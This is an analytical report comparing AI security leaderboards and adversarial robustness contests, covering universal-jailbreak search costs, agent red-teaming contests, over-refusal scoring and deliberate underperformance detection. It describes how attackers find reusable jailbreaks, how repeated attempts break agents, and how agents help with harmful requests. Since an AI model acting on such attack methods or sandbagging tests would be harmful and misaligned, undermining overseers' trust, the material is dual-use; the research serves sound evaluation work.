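FAR.AI scores a model by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", so a higher score means a better-defended model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

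Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an expert had put together. Running all of them on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried each attack on 8 requests and kept it if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
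3. They tried the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75%.

The early stages reject few good attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
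| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Other ways of estimating the cost changed the prices but not the ranking. Claude and GPT are tied, and their price is only a statistical lower limit, because even with no success in 1,000 random attacks, up to about 0.4% of such attacks could still work.

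The prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so Timm and colleagues offer them only as a relative comparison. A price also depends on more than the share of attacks that work. Attacks worked 3.5 times as often on Grok as on Gemini, but Gemini's price was 4.8 times Grok's rather than 3.5 times.

Automated graders decided whether each response counted as a failure of the safeguards. Compared with human labels on 600 examples, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real failures. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, which is below the 75% threshold for counting it. In biology the graders missed 33% of the real failures, so even an attack that always worked would appear to work on only 67%. The misses can't be quite that even, because ten attacks passed the threshold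 in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3, but the counts of successful attacks are probably still too low.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge the undercount but argue that it doesn't affect comparisons, because the graders' error rates were similar across models. The argument is convincing for Grok and Gemini but harder to check for Claude and GPT, which almost never fail and so give the graders few real failures to miss.

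The test also omits attacks that adapt to the target's responses. A clean result on this leaderboard therefore provides about as much evidence of robustness as a good AutoAttack score.

### One attempt or many

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November 2026. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

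How large the differences between models look depends on whether a leaderboard reports a failure rate or a search cost. On Gray Swan's chemical test, Google's model fails about four times as often as OpenAI's best. On FAR.AI's scale, the search cost for OpenAI's model was at least 50 times that for Google's. FAR.AI tested earlier models and partly different harms, but the two units would give different impressions even for the same pair of models.

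Real attackers can usually try again after a refusal. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot that asked 27 models single questions with no second attempts, and calls this close to the easiest test a model could face. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that every agent in a large public test eventually broke its rules, although only about one chat in 25 produced a violation.

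Arena's agent safety leaderboard shows how repeated attempts can affect results. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Arena picked 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involve cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy, and a model should refuse them. Fifteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, attempted each request five times in a sandbox with no internet access. Other models then graded whether the agent had actually helped.

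| | Share of single runs that helped | Share of requests with help in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | about 15% | 28.8% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant | 44.2% | 68.3% |

If runs were independent and every request were equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

where *p* is the chance in one run. For MiniMax this gives about 95% over five runs, well above the 68.3% that Arena measured. The formula fails because some requests succeed almost every time and others almost never, so repeating them changes little. Nobody can therefore calculate a model's five-attempt score from its one-attempt score.

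The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model X always helps with the same 10% of requests and never with the rest, while model Y has a 5% chance of helping with any request on any run. On one run, Y looks safer, at 5% compared with 10%. Over five runs, X still helps with 10% of requests, but Y helps with 23% at least once. An operator can avoid choosing a single number of attempts by publishing scores for several, much as Dong and colleagues recommended for image attacks.

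Sending the same request five times is still a weak attack. In Arena's preview, nobody followed up on a refusal or reworded the request, so the 28.8% is a low estimate of what a persistent user could get.

The transcripts also show a problem with grading only the final answer. According to 凤凰网, in 29.5% of cases the model took some action before finally refusing. A score based on the last message would count these cases as successes for the safeguards.

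### Models that refuse too much

A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would get a perfect score on the measures used by FAR.AI, Gray Swan's two weapons benchmarks and Arena. The Safety Index therefore includes a usefulness term. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, and gives refusals more weight. Both kinds of request concern the same type of harm, so a model that refuses anything to do with chemistry loses points on ordinary chemistry questions. The index combines four public evaluations with one that Artificial Analysis wrote to test whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

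Even with a usefulness term in the score, the model that refuses everything may not rank last. If refusals of harmful requests get two thirds of the weight in an ordinary average, that model scores 67, while one that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 55% of harmless ones scores 65. A harmonic mean would fix this, because it is zero whenever either part is zero. Requiring models to answer a minimum share of harmless requests would also fix it, like the floor on clean accuracy in the four-model example.

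The harmless questions also have to be hard enough. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) already included a test of excessive refusal, XSTest, alongside tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks. XSTest pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now lists it as saturated, meaning models score too well for it to distinguish between them. A board that relied on it would give nearly every new model full marks for usefulness, so the ranking would depend on refusals alone.

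*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to publish the parts separately. The researchers analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A leaderboard that counts only refusals could rank models mainly by strictness. They also found that safety benchmarks overlap heavily, so averaging several may count the same quality more than once.

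Leaderboard organizers also have to decide which requests a model should refuse. The first version of the Safety Index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgment. Limiting the scope this way serves the same purpose as checking labels in an adversarial test set.

### Robustness and capability

More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

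Some models on the 2026 boards also appear in capability rankings, and two with similar hacking skill differed fivefold in how often they helped with harmful requests. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), a 100-task test of hacking skill, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12 tasks and MiniMax M3.1 Flash solved 9. On Arena's safety board, Kimi helped with harmful requests in 8.4% of runs and MiniMax in 44.2%.

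Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks 69 models, provides a second comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points. GPT-6.1 Terra, listed there as a cheap and efficient choice, was well behind in coding but was the hardest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest, where 0.3% of attempts against it succeeded. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which came 65th for coding, was the easiest to break, at 11.4%.

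Low capability can also look like safety. Inkling 2 Small had the lowest compliance rate on Arena's safety board, at 3.6%, and a related model, Inkling-Small, ranked 68th for coding. The graders judged whether the agent had actually helped, so an agent that tried to help and failed could count as safe. An operator could check for this by giving the agents harmless tasks of the same difficulty and comparing how many each one completes.

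The opposite can happen in a hacking benchmark, where a well-guarded model may refuse tasks it could have solved. Its safeguards then lower its capability score. BB Arena reports refusals separately, which helps readers allow for this.

### Who runs the tests, and who can see them

Some operators have a commercial interest in the models they rank. According to Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company sells evaluations and safety training to companies that build models, so a developer on its tracker may also be a customer, though the tracker has a published independence policy. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build models, and Gray Swan is among the supporting partners. Arena began as a Berkeley research project in 2023 and became a company in 2025. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, and it let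 the developers see its full findings before publication so they could correct factual errors. None of this shows that any score is wrong, but it is a good reason for outsiders to be able to repeat the tests.

Secrecy makes that harder. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data. FAR.AI publishes its method but withholds some attacks, and gives the full report on request to governments, developers and established security researchers. Four of the Safety Index's five evaluations are adapted from public ones, which outsiders can inspect and developers can train on. RobustBench is the most open, with public images, attack code and models, because a faint pattern on a CIFAR-10 picture is not dangerous to publish. It would be irresponsible to publish working attacks on safeguards against chemical weapons.

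A company can also change a model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their statistical method could detect such changes and simple cases of a model deliberately underperforming on a test. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score. An operator could therefore run a short check every week and repeat the full test only when the answers shift.

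Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but tests open-weight models without separate safety classifiers. This fairly represents what a motivated attacker can do, since anyone can download an open model and run it without filters, but it doesn't show how the same model would perform inside a product that has them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst, which may partly reflect missing filters as well as weaker training.

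### What EU law asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of machines, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate. Providers must also state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. But the article does not specify a threat model, an attempt budget or a minimum robust accuracy, and it leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, so a provider could not show compliance just by citing its rank on any of these leaderboards.

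Under the original Act, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems that are high-risk because of their use and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Do leaderboards make models more robust?

FAR.AI hopes that public scores will push developers to compete on security. Improved scores after a board opens would not show that competition caused the improvement, because safeguards were already getting better. Davies reported in December 2025 that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, before any of the four boards existed. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of earlier work by the developers.

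Progress before the boards was also uneven. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert attacks that worked universally in biology fell from ten to none, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. If FAR.AI had launched its board between the two releases, a reader could have attributed either the improvement in biology or the lack of improvement elsewhere to the board.

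Comparing the domains a leaderboard covers with those it leaves out would help a little. But FAR.AI chose weapons and cyberattacks partly because developers were already putting most of their effort there, so those domains would probably have improved faster even without the leaderboard.

An operator could learn more by randomly dividing its attacks into two groups, giving developers the details of one group, and testing the next models on both. If resistance improved only against the disclosed attacks, developers had probably fixed those particular weaknesses. If it improved equally against both groups, the cause could be a general fix prompted by the disclosure or work that developers would have done anyway, and the operator could not tell which.

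## Competitions that set attackers against defenders

A contest can give outsiders a reason to attack each defence, but a leaderboard with a fixed test does not. In the image contests of 2017 and 2018, the winning defences held up well against other entrants' attacks. However, the scoring rule strongly influenced who won, and the 2017 winner failed about six months later against attackers who could study it. The large contests for language-model agents have paid only attackers.

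### NIPS 2017: every attack against every defence

Google Brain held a contest for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference (now NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes its three tracks. In the defence track, teams submitted image classifiers. In the untargeted attack track, they submitted programs that alter photographs to make an unknown classifier mislabel them. In the targeted attack track, the programs had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label chosen by the organisers.

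The organisers tested all entries on 5,000 new photographs, which they kept secret. For each batch of 100, they drew an L-infinity limit at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Attackers could not query the defences, so they made images that fooled their own models and hoped that these would fool others. The organisers then ran every defence on every attack's images:

defence score = average over all attacks of the share of images classified correctly

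An attack's score was its success rate averaged over all defences. The final round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The table shows the top five defences, the defence with the best worst-case result, and the organisers' best baseline.

| Rank | Team | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
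| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

If the organisers had ranked defences by their worst case, the entry in 24th place would have won. The average hides a defence's failure against a single attack because each attack has little weight. Judging by the published scores, 145 attacks counted, so a defence that falls from 95% to 12% under one of them loses less than 0.6 points. Many of the attacks were also weak, which raised everyone's average. Even the figure of 53.6% is generous, because it is based on one attack at a time instead of all 145 together.

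TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its defence cleaned each image with a neural network before passing it to ordinary classifiers. The team trained this denoiser on 14 kinds of attack, all at the largest limit in the contest, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017).

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (April 2018) reported that the denoiser was not robust. *CAAD 2018* (2018) adds that another defence from the contest, which resized images at random, also failed against white-box attackers. Both had resisted the contest's own attacks, so their scores were accurate for the contest's mild threat model. As Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, their proposal for the following year's contest, resisting attacks made without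 access to the model is much simpler than resisting attacks made specifically for it.

### NeurIPS 2018: the smallest change that works

The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge let attackers query each defence. For every test picture, an attack could submit up to 1,000 images of its own and see the label that the model gave each one. The pictures were 64 pixels wide and came from 200 classes. The contest set no limit on the size of the change. Each attack tried to find the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that made the model fail:

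model score = median over pictures of the smallest successful change found by any of the five best attacks

A higher score is better. If the five attacks fool a model on one picture with changes of size 2.4, 2.9, 3.1, 4.2 and 5.0, the model's result for that picture is the minimum, 2.4. Taking the minimum fixes the weakness of the 2017 average, because one good attack is enough to lower the result.

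The organisers chose the median to limit the effect of outliers, but it also does not reflect how badly a model does on nearly half of the pictures. Suppose model A's results on five pictures are 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3, and model B's are all 2. A wins with a median of 3 to B's 2, although it gets two of the five pictures wrong even when they are unaltered.

Several rules blocked tricks that stop an attack without making a model robust. A model had to give the same answer whenever it was shown the same image, so it could not use random noise to confuse attackers. It also had to process each image separately, so it could not store the original image and detect altered copies. If a model returned an error, the organisers counted that as a successful attack.

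Testing every attack against every model would have taken too much computation. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the chapter that reports the results, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) calculate that testing 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 pictures would need two billion queries, or up to 925 days on one graphics processor. The organisers held knockout rounds instead. The first round used 10 pictures and eliminated half of the entries, the next used 20, and so on until ten models and ten attacks remained. This reduced the maximum to 82 days, but a good entry could have been eliminated through bad luck with the first 10 pictures.

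The defence track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted track 63. Petuum-CMU won the defence track with three networks trained using TRADES, which balances accuracy against robustness. The second and third teams also used adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues report that Petuum-CMU beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean distance, although the official score was a median. *Guessing Smart* (2018), a paper by one of the successful attack teams, reports that denoisers were "notably absent" among the winning models.

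After the contest, the organisers tested the three winning defences with four white-box attacks. The winners kept only a small part of their advantage over the baseline models. This was better than the 2017 winner's result, but it suggests that much of the measured robustness depended on hiding the model's internals.

### A prize for never making a confident mistake

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture, however it was made. A model would label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would have the model's full code and parameters. At least three human judges would have to agree that a submitted picture clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. If the model gave such a picture the other label even once, it would count as broken.

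A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the proposal included a qualifying test. To pass, a model could abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures and had to classify the rest correctly. It also had to withstand every attack image submitted by then.

Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers "staked" it, meaning that they attached a small bounty for the first team to break it. The other half would pay for these bounties. A team could also stake its own defence by putting up the bounty itself, and would get its money back if nobody broke the defence.

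Google Brain began its competition with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues wrote a trivial defence to show that passing such a fixed test proves little. The defence added slight random noise to each image and reported only the winning label, without probabilities. Without solving the underlying problem, it completely stopped the two attacks that alter pixels, but it could not stop the third, which tries many rotations and shifts.

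The contest's code page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the warm-up results. Each model was scored on the 80% of images where it was most confident. A model trained with a version of TRADES scored at least 95% on every test in January 2019, and an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on every test in December 2019. The organisers wrote that they were verifying the December entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

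The launch appears never to have happened. The page lists no staked defence and no prizewinner, and the code last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*. The main prize was therefore almost certainly never won. This is not evidence about whether a defence could have survived for 90 days, since nobody seems to have had the chance to try.

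### FEVER 2.0: build, break and fix

FEVER 2.0 was a 2019 contest for automated fact-checkers. Each system reads a claim and decides whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. For the first two answers, the system must also find the sentences that support or refute the claim. The FEVER score is the share of claims for which the system gets both the answer and any required evidence right.

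Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, describe three rounds:

1. **Build.** Teams submitted fact-checkers. Three new systems joined four from the previous contest and a baseline.
2. **Break.** Teams wrote up to 1,000 claims each to fool these eight systems, with equal numbers for the three possible answers. Twice a day, they could try out 50 claims on the systems.
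3. **Fix.** Teams received half of these claims and used them to improve a system. The organisers kept the other half hidden for testing.

The organisers checked the claims by hand. An attacker's correctness rate *c* is the share of its claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's guidelines. Attackers competed on potency and fact-checkers on resilience:

potency of an attacker = *c* · (1 − average FEVER score of the eight systems on its claims)

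resilience of a system = Σ *c* · (system's FEVER score on each attacker's claims) / Σ *c*

Potency includes *c* because of an earlier experiment by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. Automatic paraphrasing lowered the systems' scores more than any other method they tried. But only 34% of the paraphrased claims were correct, so the method's potency was 22.3%, below the 43.5% for unaltered test claims.

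Correctness affected the contest's ranking too. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Attacker | Correct claims | Potency | Systems' average FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 84.8% | 66.8% | 21.2% |
| CUNLP | 81.4% | 55.8% | 31.5% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.7% | 51.5% | 20.4% |
| Organisers' rule-based attack | 82.3% | 49.7% | 39.7% |

NbAuzDrLqg's claims caused the most errors, but over a third of them were invalid and the team came third.

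The weighting only partly solves the problem, because the invalid claims still count. Suppose the answer key is wrong for half of an attacker's claims, and every system answers every claim correctly. The systems score 50% and the attacker gets a potency of 25%. Deleting the invalid claims first would give a potency of zero. The organisers had already checked the claims, so this would have taken little extra work.

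A fifth attacker, Papelo, submitted only claims whose right answer was "not enough information". Its potency of 64.8% would have put it second, but the organisers disqualified it for ignoring the rule on equal numbers. Without that rule, attackers could write claims only for the answer that systems handle worst.

Papelo's fact-checker came first for resilience with 37.3%, although it ranked seventh of eight on the ordinary FEVER score. DOMLIN had the best ordinary score, 68.5%, and came third for resilience with 35.8%. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.36.

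Only CUNLP entered the fix round. Its ordinary score rose from 67.1% to 68.8% and its resilience from 32.9% to 36.6%. CUNLP designed its fixes around its own attacks, which made up 26% of the weight in the resilience score, so some of the resilience gain may come from preparing for those attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2025 survey, still uses potency and resilience to compare attacks.

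### RAID: known attacks on text detectors

Entrants to a contest at COLING 2025, a computational linguistics conference, submitted programs to detect machine-written text. The contest used RAID, a collection of more than 10 million documents from 11 language models (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*). The organizers published one ranking for unaltered text and another that also included text altered by 11 attacks, such as misspellings, synonyms and letters replaced by lookalikes. There were no live attackers, and entrants knew all 11 attacks in advance and had the code for them.

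The score was the share of machine-written documents that a detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 5% of human-written ones. Fixing the false-alarm rate prevents a detector from winning by flagging everything.

Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. Leidos won the first ranking with 99.4%. Leidos and Pangram shared first place in the second with 97.7%, and their leading detectors caught more than 91% of documents under each attack. Eight of the nine teams kept the same relative order in both rankings. The exception, CNLP-NITS-PP, fell from fifth to eighth. But its fifth-place detector doesn't appear in the second ranking, so the fall may only mean that the detectors the team built for attacked text were worse.

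These high scores show that a detector can learn to handle 11 familiar attacks, but they are little evidence that it could handle a new one. Dugan and colleagues warn that detectors still generalise poorly to text from unfamiliar models and subjects. Some of the documents also contained clues to their origin. For example, only the machine-written recipes had numbered steps. When the researchers removed the most obvious clues, the score of one detector they trained fell from 92.7% to 89.7%, so these clues explain only a small part of its success.

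### Red-teaming contests for AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Members of the public tried to make AI agents in 44 simulated jobs break explicit rules, such as rules against leaking private records. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges decided whether an attack had worked, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute handled appeals.

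Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Attackers won $171,800 in prizes for the number and speed of their successes and for being first to break a model. The competition offered no prize to the developer of the most robust model.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour. The published ranking uses the number of successful attacks per session. Claude models had the lowest rates. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after attackers had practised for weeks, so it may have looked weaker than it was. Organisers can avoid this problem by adding all models at the same time.

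The organisers turned the successful attacks into a benchmark called ART. They used a stricter automated judge to remove doubtful successes, then kept up to five attacks for each combination of forbidden behaviour and model, which produced 4,700 attacks. On a single try, most of the 19 models tested failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With 10 to 100 tries, most models failed on nearly all of them.

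Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest but were also vulnerable. Source-model bias probably still favours new models a little, because nobody designed any of the attacks for them. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private and add attacks from future contests.

The researchers compared each model's vulnerability to attacks developed against other models with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but there were many exceptions. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Models from the same developer also tended to share vulnerabilities, which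 weakens the evidence about size.

Gray Swan has held 19 such contests and paid more than $1 million in prizes. The latest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and drew 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 broke a model. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate in 2025 was 3.4%, but the tasks and models were different, so the drop isn't evidence that models have become more robust.

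### Six ways to reward robustness

These contests and the proposal for the bird-or-bicycle prize contain six basic reward designs. Organisers can combine them.

| Design | What it rewards | How an entrant could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness term in the main score | The best combined result | Sacrifice whatever has little weight, or make a fixed attack fail |
| Separate robustness prize | The most robust entry, however it does otherwise | Submit a different model for each prize |
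| Qualifying threshold | Robustness among entries that are good enough to use | Tune the model to pass the qualifying test and no more |
| Simultaneous attack and defence tracks | Success against this year's entrants | Submit attacks that spare one's own defence |
| Bounties for breaking the leader | Finding real failures | Save an attack and use it on one leader after another |
| Payment held until a later attack round | Defences that last | Make a defence slow or tedious to attack |

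Leidos's best detector for unaltered RAID text was a different version from its best detector for attacked text. The rules allowed this, and both versions did well on both tests. But in a contest with a bigger trade-off between accuracy and robustness, one team could win separate prizes for each without having a model that is both accurate and robust. Requiring the same model for both prizes would prevent this.

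A qualifying test works only if entrants can't learn its answers by submitting repeatedly. The organiser can guard against this by limiting submissions or by restricting feedback, as the Ladder does for ordinary leaderboards.

A team that enters both the attack and defence tracks can design an attack that lowers its rivals' defence scores more than its own. The scoring rule determines how much this helps. One attack had less than 1% of the weight in the 2017 average, but CUNLP's attack had 26% in FEVER 2.0. In 2018, a single attack could lower every rival's score, because each defence was scored on the most damaging attack for each picture. Two of the top three defence teams that year also had attacks among the top three in the untargeted track, though there is no sign that either exploited this. An organiser can check by rescoring the defences without a team's own attacks and seeing whether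 that team still beats the others.

The bird-or-bicycle rules made it risky to save an attack for later, because the organisers would publish all attack images every week and teams that broke the same defence in the same week would share the bounty. A dishonest team could still submit a weak defence and have a friend collect the bounty for breaking it. To guard against this, a review board would choose which defences received bounties from the prize fund. Teams that funded the bounties on their own defences would gain nothing from the trick, since they would be paying the friend themselves.

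Bounties for the total number of breaks also encourage attackers to repeat an easy success many times, which reveals little about the most robust models. The 2025 contest partly offset this with its prizes for being first to break a model.

Delaying the prize payment helps only if capable people attack the defence in the meantime. The 2017 deadline was 1 October, and the paper describing a successful attack on TSAIL's defence appeared the following April. A 90-day delay would have ended around New Year, so TSAIL would still have collected the prize unless a bounty had attracted attackers sooner. An organiser could set aside part of the prize fund to hire experts for the same number of hours on each finalist, so that tedious defences get as much attention as interesting ones.

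### A score that leaves out clean accuracy

A results table from a course at Paris-Dauphine University shows how a simple total can encourage the wrong trade. LAMSADE's *Result table* (2025) lists each entry's clean accuracy and its accuracy under two versions of PGD, one with an L-infinity limit and one with an L2 limit. The total that determines the order is the sum of the two accuracies under attack. Five of the entries are:

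| Place | Entry | Clean | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BestOf2023-1 | 62.5 | 70.19 | 70.81 | 141.0 |
| 2 | BestOf2024-1 | 62.5 | 51.35 | 63.4 | 114.74 |
| 3 | BestOf2024-2 | 81.25 | 52.49 | 59.51 | 112.0 |
| 4 | exocet | 98.75 | 41.91 | 58.32 | 100.23 |
| 18 | the-taithon-canon | 6.25 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

Clean accuracy earns no points of its own, so exocet's 98.75% adds nothing to its score. The model is the best student entry, behind three reference models that the teachers entered. If clean accuracy counted as much as each of the other two scores, exocet would move up to second, with 199.0 points to the leader's 203.5. It would win if clean accuracy counted at least 1.13 times as much as each of the other two.

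Like any ranking by robust accuracy, the total indirectly rewards some clean accuracy, but it gives no credit for images that a model gets right only when they are unaltered. A student would move up the table by gaining one point under attack, even while losing 20 points on such images.

The entry in 18th place scored exactly 10% under both attacks, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer in a test with ten equally common classes. No attack could change that model's answer. On the L-infinity attack alone, the entry still scored higher than ten others, including the course's own base model.

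Adding the clean column to the total would be a good fix only if the course first measured clean accuracy on the same images as the attacks. The leader's clean accuracy is lower than its accuracy under attack, which should not happen if both come from the same images. All but one of the clean figures are multiples of 6.25, as they would be if the course had measured them on only 16 images, which would give a standard error of about 12 points.

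### What case reports cannot show

None of these contests ran twice under different rules, so nobody knows how much the reward design affected the results. Denoising won in 2017, when attackers couldn't query the defences, and adversarial training won in 2018, when they could. The new rule may have caused the change, but the contests also used different images and scoring formulas, and researchers had published the attack on the 2017 winner before the second contest opened.

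Rafael Moraes would have won in 2017 if the organisers had ranked the same entries by worst case. But rescoring old entries can't show what the other 106 teams would have built if they had known that the worst case would count. TSAIL might have prepared differently and won anyway.

An organiser could test this directly by randomly assigning registered teams to one of two scoring rules. Both groups would work on the same task for the same time. Hired attackers who didn't know which rule each team had been assigned would then attack the best entries from each group. With around 100 teams, as in 2017, even this experiment could detect only a fairly large difference between the rules.
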